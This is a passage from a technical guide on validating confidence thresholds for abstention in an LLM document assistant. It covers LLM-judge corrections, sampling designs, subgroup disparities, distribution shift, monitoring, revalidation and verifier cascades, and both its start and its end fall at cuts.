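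The table overstates the savings when errors are rare. Both methods rely on normal approximations, and 41% of 600 labels would contain only about eight unsupported answers, including three that the judge missed. Feng and colleagues say in their abstract that their method controls false approvals in finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. If a judge happened to catch all five errors in a small human-labelled sample, their formula would treat its sensitivity as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. They acknowledge that the approximation is weak for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future fix. Until then, a company with only a few dozen labelled errors is safer using human labels and the exact test.

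Lee and colleagues checked when correcting for a judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. According to their formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must be at least 85% when half the answers are wrong, and at least 97% when 3.3% are wrong.

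If the share of wrong answers changes after calibration but the judge's two rates do not, the correction remains valid, while prediction-powered inference needs new human labels. But the judge's rates would have to stay the same among accepted answers, which is doubtful if the company changes the threshold.

Another approach is to use judge labels only where the judge is confident and send the rest to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a threshold for the judge, so that the error rate among its verdicts stays below a chosen limit. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, a person decides. For a validation set, the limit would have to be very strict, because an error rate of 3% allows 18 wrong labels in 600 answers, almost as many as the 20 errors the company has to find.

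### Which answers people should label

The simplest design is to label a random sample of accepted answers. The system can score every answer first, so people don't have to label answers that it would withhold. Every accepted answer has the same chance of selection, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies directly.

The alternative is to sample each score band at its own rate. Suppose the company labels 300 answers from each of the top two bands and finds 6 unsupported in the first and 18 in the second. The raw rate is 24 in 600, or 4.0%, which is too high because the riskier band supplies half the sample but only a third of the accepted answers. Weighting each band's error rate by its share of accepted answers, $W_b$, corrects this:

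$$\hat r = \sum_b W_b\,\frac{e_b}{n_b} = \frac{2}{3}\times 2\% + \frac{1}{3}\times 6\% = 3.3\%,$$

where $e_b$ is the number of errors among the $n_b$ answers labelled in band $b$.

The best split of labels between these two bands would reduce the number the company needs by only about 8%, because the bands' error rates are fairly similar. For estimating the base risk over all five bands, the best split would reduce the number by about 40%. A weighted estimate also needs a different confidence bound. If the company computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each band at half of δ and combines the two with the same weights, the result is 6.0%, which exceeds the limit. With a random sample and the same estimated rate, the bound was 4.8%. Sampling by score band is therefore useful for comparing scores or exploring thresholds, but a random sample is better for the final certificate.

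A judge's flags can also guide the sampling, with people labeling every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Take the 600 accepted answers again, with 20 flags from the judge that catches 60% of errors. Checking only the flagged answers would confirm all 20 errors but miss the 13 or so that the judge didn't flag. Suppose people also label a random half of the 580 unflagged answers and find 7 errors. Each of these stands for two, so the estimate is 20 + 14 = 34 errors, or 5.7%.

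In general, if answer $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being labelled, an error found in it counts as $1/\pi_i$ errors. An unsupported answer then contributes $1/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is, provided every accepted answer has some chance of being labelled. A team that never samples the answers on which the scorer and the judge agree cannot find the errors they share.

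## Subgroups, changed inputs and changed models

The company's certificate covers the average over accepted answers, and some groups can be much worse than the average. Suppose 500 of the 600 accepted answers came from typed documents and 100 from scanned contracts, and each group contains 10 of the 20 errors. The selective risk is 3.3% overall but 2% for typed documents and 10% for scanned contracts, so an employee who works mainly with scanned contracts gets an unsupported answer about one time in ten.

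This could happen if the software that turns scans into text misreads figures. If it reads a late fee of 3% as 8%, the assistant answers 8%, and the checker gives that answer a high score because it checks against the same faulty text. A labeller who opens the original scan marks the answer as unsupported.

### Groups that gain less from abstention

The table extends the example to all 1,000 answers.

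| Source | Answers | Unsupported | Released at 0.8 | Unsupported among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed documents | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 500 (62.5%) | 10 (2%) |
| Scanned contracts | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) | 10 (10%) |

Without a threshold, the error rate for scanned contracts is 1.6 times the rate for typed documents. With the threshold, both rates fall, but the rate for scanned contracts is five times the rate for typed documents. The system also withholds a larger share of the answers about scanned contracts, so employees who need these contracts get fewer and less reliable answers than those who need typed documents.

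Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups while average accuracy improves, so checking only the average can make the rule seem to work well. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, they observed this in models that rely on spurious correlations, meaning features that often accompany the right answer without determining it. Accuracy without abstention strongly indicated how large the gap would become. Abstention worked better on models that were equally accurate for every group before abstention. Jones and colleagues therefore recommended training such models, and used a method that focuses on the worst-performing group.

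Abstention helps some groups less than others, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that it may even reduce accuracy for the groups on which the model is already least accurate, because its uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured abstention rates in software that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly. A single threshold that withheld 20% of predictions overall withheld 19–22% for each gender category, but 15–18% for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The paper found no group with more abstentions than the difficulty of its predictions would explain, so it does not call these differences unfair. It notes that equal abstention rates would require a separate threshold for each group.

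Making abstention rates more equal across subgroups often makes error rates less equal, and vice versa. To bring the error rate for scanned contracts down to 5%, the company would have to withhold more than half of those answers. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups disproportionately. It proposes deciding uncertain cases in a small subgroup by consistency with the broader subgroups it belongs to, and abstaining only if the data rule out every fixed prediction. The company would then be judging scanned contracts partly by typed documents, which is unwise if the scanning software causes the errors.

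### Separate thresholds and merged groups

The company can instead fix the groups in advance, divide the failure probability δ between them, and require each group to meet the 5% limit. With a δ of 2.5% for each group, typed documents pass at a threshold of 0.8, with an upper bound of 3.6%, but scanned contracts fail, with a bound of 17.6%.

A stricter threshold for scanned contracts might be safe, but the company may not have enough labels to show it. Suppose 60 of the scanned-contract answers score above 0.9 and all are supported. The threshold still fails, because at δ = 2.5% the test requires at least 72 released answers even with no errors. The company should sample more answers about scanned contracts directly, since certifying one group requires only a random sample of that group. A random sample of all answers would yield just 60 useful labels per 1,000.

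Dividing δ unequally also helps. If the company gives typed documents 1% and scanned contracts 4%, typed documents still pass, with a bound of 4.0%, and the minimum for scanned contracts falls from 72 answers to 63. Priye and colleagues found that unequal shares raised certified coverage by an average of 3.8 percentage points using the true error rates, and by 1.1 points using rates estimated from a sample. The operator must fix the shares before seeing the certification labels.

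Until scanned contracts pass, the company can send all answers about them to review. Coverage falls from 60% to 50%, and the 100 extra reviews catch 10 errors. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the company breaks even.

Splitting the data into more groups can raise coverage, because each group can use the threshold that suits it. In Priye and colleagues' tests on a recommendation system with a 20% risk limit, certified coverage rose from 65% with one group to 79% with two. It fell to 47% with 18 groups because each had too few labels. For a model that calls software tools, coverage fell from 79% with one group to 41% with four.

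An operator can merge small groups to pool their labels. Merging scanned contracts with scanned letters is reasonable if the same software fault affects both. Merging them with typed documents would only restore the original certificate, which hid the problem. Priye and colleagues tested the effect of merging only related groups, using requests to a conversational assistant from 18 subject areas. When they allowed merges only within a subject area, certified coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six of the 18 areas had any certified group.

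The operator can also define a hierarchy of groups in advance, such as scanned leases within scanned contracts within all scanned documents. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Priye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that falls back to a parent group when it cannot certify a smaller one. The guarantee then covers the average over the parent group, so the company would still not know the error rate for leases.

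### Three ways the data can change

Let $w_g$ be the share of accepted answers that belong to group $g$, and $r_g$ the error rate among them. The overall selective risk is

$$R = \sum_g w_g r_g.$$

Three kinds of distribution shift affect this sum differently.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are new | Employees start asking about leases from a firm the company has bought | Adds a group whose error rate nobody has measured |
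| The mix of easy and hard cases | More questions concern scanned contracts | Changes $w_g$ |
| The error rate for the same inputs | The company revises the handbook, but the search system still returns the old copy | Changes $r_g$ |

With the rates in the example, selective risk reaches the 5% limit when scanned contracts make up 37.5% of accepted answers. The system accepts a smaller share of answers about scanned contracts, so this happens when they account for about 43% of questions, compared with 20% in the calibration data. Selective risk would reach the limit without the assistant getting worse at either kind of document.

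Separate thresholds for each group protect against a change in the mix of groups. If every group's error rate is at most 5%, the overall rate is too, whatever the proportions. The overall rate can still exceed 5% if a new group appears or the error rate rises within an existing group.

### How thresholds perform on new data

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on models that choose from a list of options. They calibrated on four ordinary tasks, with some data from two unfamiliar ones, then tested on nine altered or new data sets. These included bank customers' requests with 77 possible labels, news articles with a different mix of topics, and familiar questions with the options reordered. They trained each of two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, three times and tested each run on all nine data sets, which gave 27 tests per model.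 The target risk was 10%.

| Abstention rule | Tests over the limit, 0.6B / 4B | Average coverage | Average selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 5 / 3 of 27 | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% |
| Highest option probability | 15 / 5 of 27 | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 / 9 of 27 | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% |

The same certification procedure set the thresholds for the learned score and the highest probability, so the difference in their results comes from the scores themselves. A probability of 0.6 for the best option means something different with two options than with 77. The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the best two, which probably explains why its threshold transfers better. The third rule builds a set of plausible options and answers only when the set contains a single one. It guarantees how often the set includes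 the right option, not the error rate among released answers, so its poor result is unsurprising. All the counts are rough because the three runs share the same test questions.

Even the learned score could not reliably detect a missing answer. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, leaving only wrong choices, the rule with that score and the same pooled threshold abstained on only 36% of questions with the smaller model and 17% with the larger one. A document assistant faces the same problem when the sources do not contain the answer. A distance measure of how unfamiliar an input looked didn't help either. Used alone, it ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, about the same as chance.

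Larger changes make a fixed threshold fail more often. Kotte set thresholds on one data set, such as general-knowledge questions, and applied them to another, such as real search queries. The selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Base risks on the new data sets were 40% to 84%, so any rule that met the limit would have had to withhold between a third and four-fifths of the answers. The two transfers that met the limit withheld nearly everything.

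A team that tests a transfer in one direction can't assume that it works in the other. Moon calibrated OLMo's confidence on TriviaQA and applied that calibration to another set of questions, PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had answered none.

Random splits of one data set cannot reveal any of this, because both halves contain the same mix. When Kotte instead split the data by their original order, such as the publication date of news articles, a fixed threshold broke the limit in 15 of 25 settings. The company can run a similar check by calibrating on older questions and testing on those from the most recent month.

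### Reweighting old labels

If only the mix has changed, the company can reuse its old labels by giving each one the weight

$$\frac{\text{new share of the group}}{\text{old share of the group}}.$$

If scanned contracts rise from one-sixth to half of accepted answers, each scanned-contract label gets a weight of 3 and each typed-document label a weight of 0.6. The 20 errors, 10 from each document type, then count as $10 \times 3 + 10 \times 0.6 = 36$ in 600, which gives the correct error rate of 6%.

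The exact binomial test does not work with weighted data. One alternative to weighting is to discard labels at random until the sample has the new mix. The company would keep all 100 scanned-contract answers and one in five of the typed-document answers, for a total of 200. This discards two-thirds of the sample, so the upper bound becomes looser.

Priye and colleagues tried this with requests that a model had to route to the right service. When requests outside the system's scope made up 30% of the total, the old thresholds gave a precision of 0.753 against a target of 0.90, so about a quarter of the released decisions were wrong. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised precision to 0.935, at a coverage of 0.455. In practice, an operator usually has to estimate the proportions. Reweighting with estimates left coverage higher, at 0.687, but raised precision to only 0.867, below the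 target.

Reweighting cannot correct for a change in the error rate on the same inputs. The groups keep their old shares, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays the same. Priye and colleagues simulated this case by turning some confident correct decisions into errors. With a 5% change, using new labels restored precision to 0.913 but cut coverage roughly in half, to 0.517. With a 10% change, the procedure certified no threshold in any run.

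### Updating the threshold after each answer

Online methods adjust the threshold as feedback arrives, so they do not assume that new questions resemble old ones. In the version that Kotte tested, called adaptive conformal inference, let $e_t$ be 1 if the system releases a wrong answer to question $t$, and 0 if the answer is right or withheld. The update is

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \gamma\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

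where $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With a 5% target and $\gamma$ = 0.01, each released error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and every other outcome lowers it by 0.0005. The steps cancel out when one question in 20 leads to a released error. The formula printed in Kotte's paper has the opposite sign, which would lower the threshold after an error and release more answers.

Like conformal risk control, this method limits released errors as a share of all questions. In the running example, the threshold would settle between 0.5 and 0.7, where 5% of questions lead to a released error but about 6.3% of released answers are unsupported. The method lowers the threshold after each abstention, so it gradually becomes more permissive during a long run of difficult questions.

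The method worked well in Kotte's tests when the data changed gradually. With the data in their original order, it reduced the share of settings over the limit from 60% to 4%. It did not help with the 16 transfers between data sets. With every step size Kotte tried, 14 of them still exceeded the limit on selective risk.

Kotte proves that no choice of step size could give a guarantee here, because the method receives feedback only on released answers. To get feedback on a new kind of question, it must release answers that may be wrong. A monitor that also received feedback on withheld answers stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. In easier tests, one of them with a 40% limit, it released 65–97% of outputs. But it needs a label for every answer, which few operators can obtain without an automatic verifier.

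*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that works with less feedback. ExAUL keeps a weight for each of 1,000 candidate thresholds and draws one at random for each question, favouring those with larger weights. If the system releases the answer, the user marks it right or wrong. The method then updates every candidate that would have made the same decision. For example, if an answer with a score of 0.85 is released and marked wrong, all thresholds at or below 0.85 lose weight. This gets much more information from each mark than updating only the chosen threshold would.

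In ExAUL's loss function, the penalty for an abstention is slightly more than α times the penalty for a released error. By Chow's rule, the best threshold under that loss releases only answers whose individual chance of error is below about α, which is stricter than keeping the average chance of error among released answers below α. With a 5% target and 30,000 questions, the best of the running example's thresholds would be 0.9, with 40% coverage, although 0.8 also meets the limit.

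The guarantee covers the whole stream of questions and becomes useful only after a very large number of them. With 30,000 questions, 60% coverage and δ = 5%, Lee and colleagues' formula allows selective risk to exceed the target by about 12 percentage points. Reducing this allowance to one point would take more than four million questions. In their experiments, the method did better than the formula guarantees, but it did not always reach the target. With a 10% target and GPT-5.4, selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and the rest from TriviaQA, and 13.8% when four-fifths came from Natural Questions. Across these experiments, the error rate was 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA, so the average could again be near the target while the rate on Natural Questions was far above it.

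The feedback in those experiments came from a language model that could see the reference answer. It agreed with human annotators on about 92% of a sample of responses. Real users know less, so an employee who reads that the leave allowance is 20 days may give the answer a thumbs-up without knowing that the company has raised it to 25. Ratings measure whether users are satisfied, so a company that uses them to set its threshold may release more answers that merely sound right.

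### Auditing accepted answers

The company's reviewers check only withheld answers, so their daily labels don't measure how many accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a new version of the model starts making confident errors, and the number of unsupported answers among the 600 accepted rises from 20 to 40. If the reviewers still find about 120 unsupported answers among the 400 withheld, they will not detect the increase.

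The company therefore needs to label a random sample of accepted answers as well. If it labels 100 a week, it should expect 3.3 errors, or 6.7 if the error rate doubles. These numbers are small enough that chance can easily hide the difference. The table shows how often a weekly audit would find seven or more errors.

| True selective risk | Expected errors in 100 | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
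| 3.3% | 3.3 | 5% |
| 5.0% | 5.0 | 23% |
| 6.7% | 6.7 | 50% |

An alarm at seven errors would go off by mistake about once every 20 weeks. On average, it would take two weeks to go off if the risk doubled, and more than four if the risk rose only to 5%. The company could instead add up four weeks of audits and sound the alarm at 20 errors in 400. This would detect a doubling about 93% of the time, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm, but the company would learn of the change only after a month.

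If 1,000 questions arrive each week, the audit adds 100 accepted answers to the 400 that reviewers already check. The company must choose these 100 at random, because user complaints miss errors that users don't notice. Scanned contracts need their own sample, because a random 100 would include only about 17 answers about them, with 1.7 expected errors, and even a doubling of their error rate would be hard to detect. If the company instead samples 50 answers about scanned contracts and 50 others, it can expect 5 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. It can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of accepted answers.

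The monitor that Priye and colleagues tested was much less sensitive to small changes. It labelled 5% of the traffic and watched two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for repeated testing. When the error rate for the same inputs changed by 2.5%, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. By the time such a monitor raises an alarm, users have already received most of the additional wrong answers.

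Changes in the mix are easier to detect, and the company can do so without labels. Saeed and colleagues tested several detectors on streams in which the proportions of the correct labels changed. Detectors that monitored the model's confidence or the distance from familiar inputs found only 0–1% of these changes, because each input still looked normal. A detector that compared how often the model predicted each label with the counts from the calibration period found 95% for one model and 99% for the other, usually after about 36 inputs. It also gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams. The company could count how many accepted answers come from each type of document.

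Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm does not reliably fix the problem. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Saeed and colleagues found that switching reduced the share of streams over the limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On another data set, switching raised the share from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, because the stricter threshold withheld more answers without making the released ones safer.

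### When to validate again

The company should validate the threshold again whenever it changes a part of the system that affects the answers, their scores or their labels. The old labels remain useful after only some of these changes.

| Change | What may go wrong | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | New kinds of error, possibly with high scores | The questions; the new answers need labels |
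| Prompt | Answers become longer, more confident or less tied to the sources | The questions |
| Retriever | The model receives different passages, so its answers change | The questions |
| Scorer or judge | The same threshold releases different answers | The labelled answers, with new scores |
| Source collection | Supported answers become unsupported, and the reverse | The questions, if people still ask them |

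A change of scorer is the easiest to check, because the answers and their labels stay the same. The company can rescore its 1,000 labelled answers and repeat the test, as long as nobody used them to build or choose the new scorer. This works only because people labelled answers at every score. If they had labelled only the 600 accepted answers, the company would have no labels for other answers that the new scorer might accept.

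*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied by more than a factor of three between them. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1 score by 28 points. Differences in the models' headline scores did not predict how much the false-alarm rate would change with another model's threshold, or whether it would rise or fall.

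Providers can also update a hosted model without the operator noticing. The operator can detect this by scoring a fixed set of answers every week. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses such a set to compare versions of a judge, and recalibrates if they disagree on more than 10% of the items. In simulations based on three version changes, any disagreement trigger between 2% and 12% led to the best choice each time.

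A 10% trigger would be too loose for the company. If a new scorer moved 12 more unsupported answers above the threshold, only 1.2% of the 1,000 decisions would change, but the error rate would rise from 3.3% (20 in 600) to 5.2% (32 in 612). The company should use disagreement on the fixed set only to detect a change, then count the errors again.

A threshold revalidated on a small sample can also exceed its error limit. After updating two models for new tasks, Saeed and colleagues certified a new threshold for each task on 160 labelled items, with a 10% limit on errors among released answers. On the original tasks, the smaller model released 64.5% of its answers, and 11.6% of those were wrong. On a set of financial news topics, the two models released only 1% and 7% of their answers, with error rates of 40% and 27% respectively.

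Frequent revalidation also increases the chance of approving an unsafe threshold. If the company revalidates 12 times a year at δ = 5%, the chance of approving at least one could reach 46% if the samples are independent. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the company would have to run each test at about δ = 0.4%, and 20 errors in 600 would no longer pass. Grouping several planned changes into one release lets the company validate less often and use a larger sample each time.

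## Passing abstentions to a slower or stronger verifier

At a threshold of 0.8, the company's assistant withholds 400 of every 1,000 answers, although the documents support 280 of them. Before sending the withheld answers to people, the company can run a slower or more expensive check and release the ones that pass. Engineers call this a cascade. It starts with the cheapest check and moves to the next one only when the current check's confidence is too low.

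### What can come next

| Next step | Helps when | Doesn't help when |
|---|---|---|
| Search again | The first search missed the document that settles the question | No document covers the question |
| Draw more samples | The model was guessing | The model repeats the same error every time |
| Ask a larger judge | The first checker misread the source or couldn't follow the reasoning | The judge makes the same mistake, or the source text is wrong |
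| Run an exact check | A program can test the claim | Nothing can be computed or looked up |

A new search changes the evidence, so the system has to write and score a new answer. An exact check might run generated code on test cases or look up an employee's leave allowance in the payroll database. This kind of check avoids a language model's errors of judgment but covers only what it tests. Code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, and if a language model writes the database query, the query can retrieve the wrong record.

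A larger judge helps most when the verdict takes reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive OpenAI model. When a judge could read the verdict directly from the text, as when checking an answer against supplied evidence, Jev was within about two percentage points of GPT-6 Astra. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Both models were almost always right about code whose bug was visible in the text, but Jev fell far behind when the judge had to trace what the code did.

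### When a cascade saves money

Let the first check cost $c_1$ per answer and the second $c_2$, and let $d$ be the share of answers that the first check defers. The expected cost per answer is

$$C = c_1 + d\,c_2.$$

Running the second check on every answer would cost $c_2$, so the cascade is cheaper when

$$d < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

If the second check costs 20 times as much as the first, the cascade saves money as long as it defers fewer than 95% of answers. At the company's deferral rate of 40%, the cascade costs 45% as much as using the second check on every answer. If the second check costs only twice as much as the first, that figure rises to 90%.

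A weak first stage can defer so many cases that little or no saving remains. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) required a small judge to be 97% accurate on the cases it kept. With the resulting thresholds, it deferred 92% to 100% of cases to a stronger judge, and deferring the same share at random worked about as well.

The formula should use the second check's average cost on deferred answers, which may be higher than its average on all answers. Li, Miao and colleagues' cascade deferred to GPT-6 on 31% of 1,610 pairs of responses, but it cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 on every pair. Jev costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6, so most of the difference probably comes from harder cases needing more computation.

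*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends continuing to the next stage only if the expected gain in quality, given the results so far, covers that stage's full cost, including any check of its output. The cost of the first check doesn't count because it has already been spent.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade of judges that compare two responses and predict which one most people prefer. A judge that isn't confident passes the case to a stronger judge. If the last judge isn't confident either, the system abstains.

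The judges' own probabilities were a poor measure of confidence. On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities had an ECE of 0.217. Jung and colleagues replaced them with what they call simulated annotators. They collect a few example judgments from each of several people, usually five examples from each of five people. They then prompt the judge once per person, with that person's examples, and average the results. If $p_j(y \mid x)$ is the probability of verdict $y$ on case $x$ with person $j$'s examples, the confidence is

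$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the five prompts give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.7.

This reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, AUROC rose from 0.457, which is worse than chance, to 0.632. Given examples with random labels, GPT-4-turbo still reached an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705, so most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, random labels hardly improved AUROC, while real ones raised it from 0.731 to 0.755.

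The researchers set a threshold for each judge by fixed-sequence testing with an exact binomial bound. They test the cheapest judge on all the calibration cases, then each later judge on the cases that the earlier ones withheld. Each judge gets an equal share of δ. If every judge disagrees with people on at most a share α of the cases it decides, the cascade does too, because its disagreement rate is a weighted average of theirs. The guarantee is therefore

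$$P(\text{verdict matches the human majority} \mid \text{some judge decides}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and it holds for at least a share $1-\delta$ of calibration sets.

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, with δ = 10%. The data came from TL;DR, Chatbot Arena and Auto-J, a benchmark for judges. The researchers randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. A split counts as a success if agreement on the test set reached the target. The last column is calculated from the published coverage and the share of decisions that each judge made.

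| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that succeeded | Decisions made by GPT-4 | Cases that reached GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% | 69% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% | 48% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% | 70% |

GPT-4 made a minority of the decisions, but it also examined every case that no judge decided. As a result, on Chatbot Arena it examined nearly half of all cases but made 17.5% of the decisions.

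The cost depends mainly on the number of prompts. On Chatbot Arena, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case, counting only the fees for OpenAI's models. That is 43% less than giving GPT-4 all five prompts every time, the comparison behind the paper's claim of a 40% saving. With one simulated annotator, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as a single GPT-4 pass, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. At a target of 80% agreement with people, the one-annotator version covered 77.6% of cases at 0.22 times the cost. GPT-4 alone would have missed that target, because it agreed with people on 77.8% of cases.

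A stronger judge cannot settle every case the cascade withholds, because people themselves disagree on some of them. When Jung and colleagues collected several human judgments per case, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority verdict on cases the cascade decided, compared with 82% on those it withheld.

When the calibration and test data compared different chatbots, coverage fell more than reliability. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of splits, at 55.4% coverage. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) keeps the cascade but replaces simulated annotators with a learned confidence score and reports more reliable agreement on four data sets.

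### Shortening the list before deciding

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to choosing the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses. With more options, each one gets a smaller share of the judge's probability, and higher confidence no longer reliably means fewer errors. The method first shortens the list, then decides whether to choose a response or abstain.

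1. For each calibration case, the operator records where the judge ranked the response that people preferred.
2. The operator uses the same rule as in conformal factuality to choose a cut-off rank, $k$, from these ranks. If $k$ is 3, the system keeps the judge's top three responses for each new case.
3. Within this shortlist, the system measures the gap between the judge's choice and the runner-up. It accepts the choice if the gap reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a stronger judge.

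A fixed-sequence test sets the threshold so that, among cases whose shortlist contains the preferred response, at most a share ε of accepted choices are wrong. The two limits together guarantee agreement of at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$, or 81% if both are 10%.

This product requires an extra assumption. The 10% limit on leaving out the preferred response is an average over all cases, while the guarantee covers only accepted ones. If the system accepted half the cases and all the omissions fell in that half, the shortlist would miss the preferred response in 20% of accepted cases, and the guarantee would drop to 72%. Li, Zhou and colleagues assume that the omission rate doesn't rise as the threshold gets stricter, which was approximately true in their data. An operator could avoid the assumption by fixing $k$ on separate data, then testing the final choices directly and counting every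 omission as an error.

With ten responses per case and an 81% agreement target, the judge GPT-OSS-120B decided 70% of TL;DR cases with a shortlist and 56% without one. Agreement reportedly met the target in 96.8% of splits with a shortlist and 76.4% without one. The lower figure is hard to explain, because fixed-sequence testing remains valid even when higher confidence does not mean lower risk. It also conflicts with the paper's report that agreement without a shortlist averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that average and spread, at most about one split in six could have fallen below 81%, but a 76.4% success rate means that about one in four did.

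The method also works in a cascade. Two Llama models followed by GPT-OSS-120B decided 81% of cases, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. The paper reports that three-stage cascades called their strongest model for fewer than 30% of cases, but this counts only decided cases. With undecided cases included, about 42% reached GPT-OSS-120B.

### Validating the whole cascade

The company's certificate covers only the first stage, which released 600 answers with 20 errors (3.3%). Suppose a second verifier checks the 400 withheld answers, of which 120 are unsupported. If it catches 80% of the unsupported answers and clears 90% of the sound ones, it releases 24 unsupported answers and 252 sound ones. The two stages together then release 876 answers with 44 errors, just over the 5% limit. The next table keeps the 90% clearance rate and varies the catch rate.

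| Unsupported answers caught | Released by the second verifier | Left for people | Released in total | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 264 | 136 | 864 | 32 | 3.7% |
| 80% | 276 | 124 | 876 | 44 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 300 | 100 | 900 | 68 | 7.6% |

Even if the second verifier catches 80% of unsupported answers, 8.7% of the answers it releases are unsupported, because such a high share of the answers it receives are unsupported. A verifier that catches fewer of them also sends fewer answers to human reviewers, so a company that tracked only the length of its review queue would prefer the 60% verifier.

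The company should therefore run the complete cascade on its labelled answers and apply the exact test to the total. The 44 errors in 876 give an upper bound of 6.4%, which exceeds the 5% limit. To pass, the second verifier would have to catch at least 108 of the 120 unsupported answers. The company can also use fixed-sequence testing to choose the second threshold. It could fix the order of tests in advance, starting with the first stage alone at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8, then adding the second verifier with a strict threshold and relaxing that threshold step by step.

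Certifying each stage separately, as Jung and colleagues do, is stricter. With δ split equally, each stage must pass at 2.5%. The company's first stage would fail, because the relevant probability for 20 errors in 600 is 3.2%. With a larger sample the first stage might pass, but the second verifier would still have to catch 114 of the 120. The guarantee would then hold for each stage, however, so a good first stage couldn't make up for a bad second one.

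Jung and colleagues' proof also has a gap, because it treats the cases that reach a later judge as a fresh sample even though the earlier judge's threshold depends on some of the same labels. Their success rates of 90–91% suggest this did little harm, but testing the whole cascade on separate data avoids the problem. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) divides the permitted risk into a budget for each stage. It fixes the budgets and thresholds before using the certification data, then uses the results from all stages together to decide whether the cascade can be deployed.

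Tuning the stages together is useful but doesn't replace this test. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) adjusts the thresholds of a small and a large model to reduce a single measure of risk for the whole system. But while the system is in use, new labels come only from cases it withholds, so they don't directly show how many released answers are wrong. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a threshold that was chosen on 200 cases to keep errors below 10% but gave a 14% error rate on new cases. The upper confidence bound on the original cases was already 11.6%, so requiring that bound to be below 10% would have ruled out the threshold.

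### Errors that successive verifiers share

A second verifier with a high overall accuracy may still catch few of the errors that reach it, if it finds the same cases hard. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, quantifies this for cascades in which the second model writes a new answer. Let the two models be right on shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of questions, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the AUROC of the first model's confidence score for predicting whether each model is right. Averaged over all deferral rates, the gain in accuracy from using the score instead of deferring at random is

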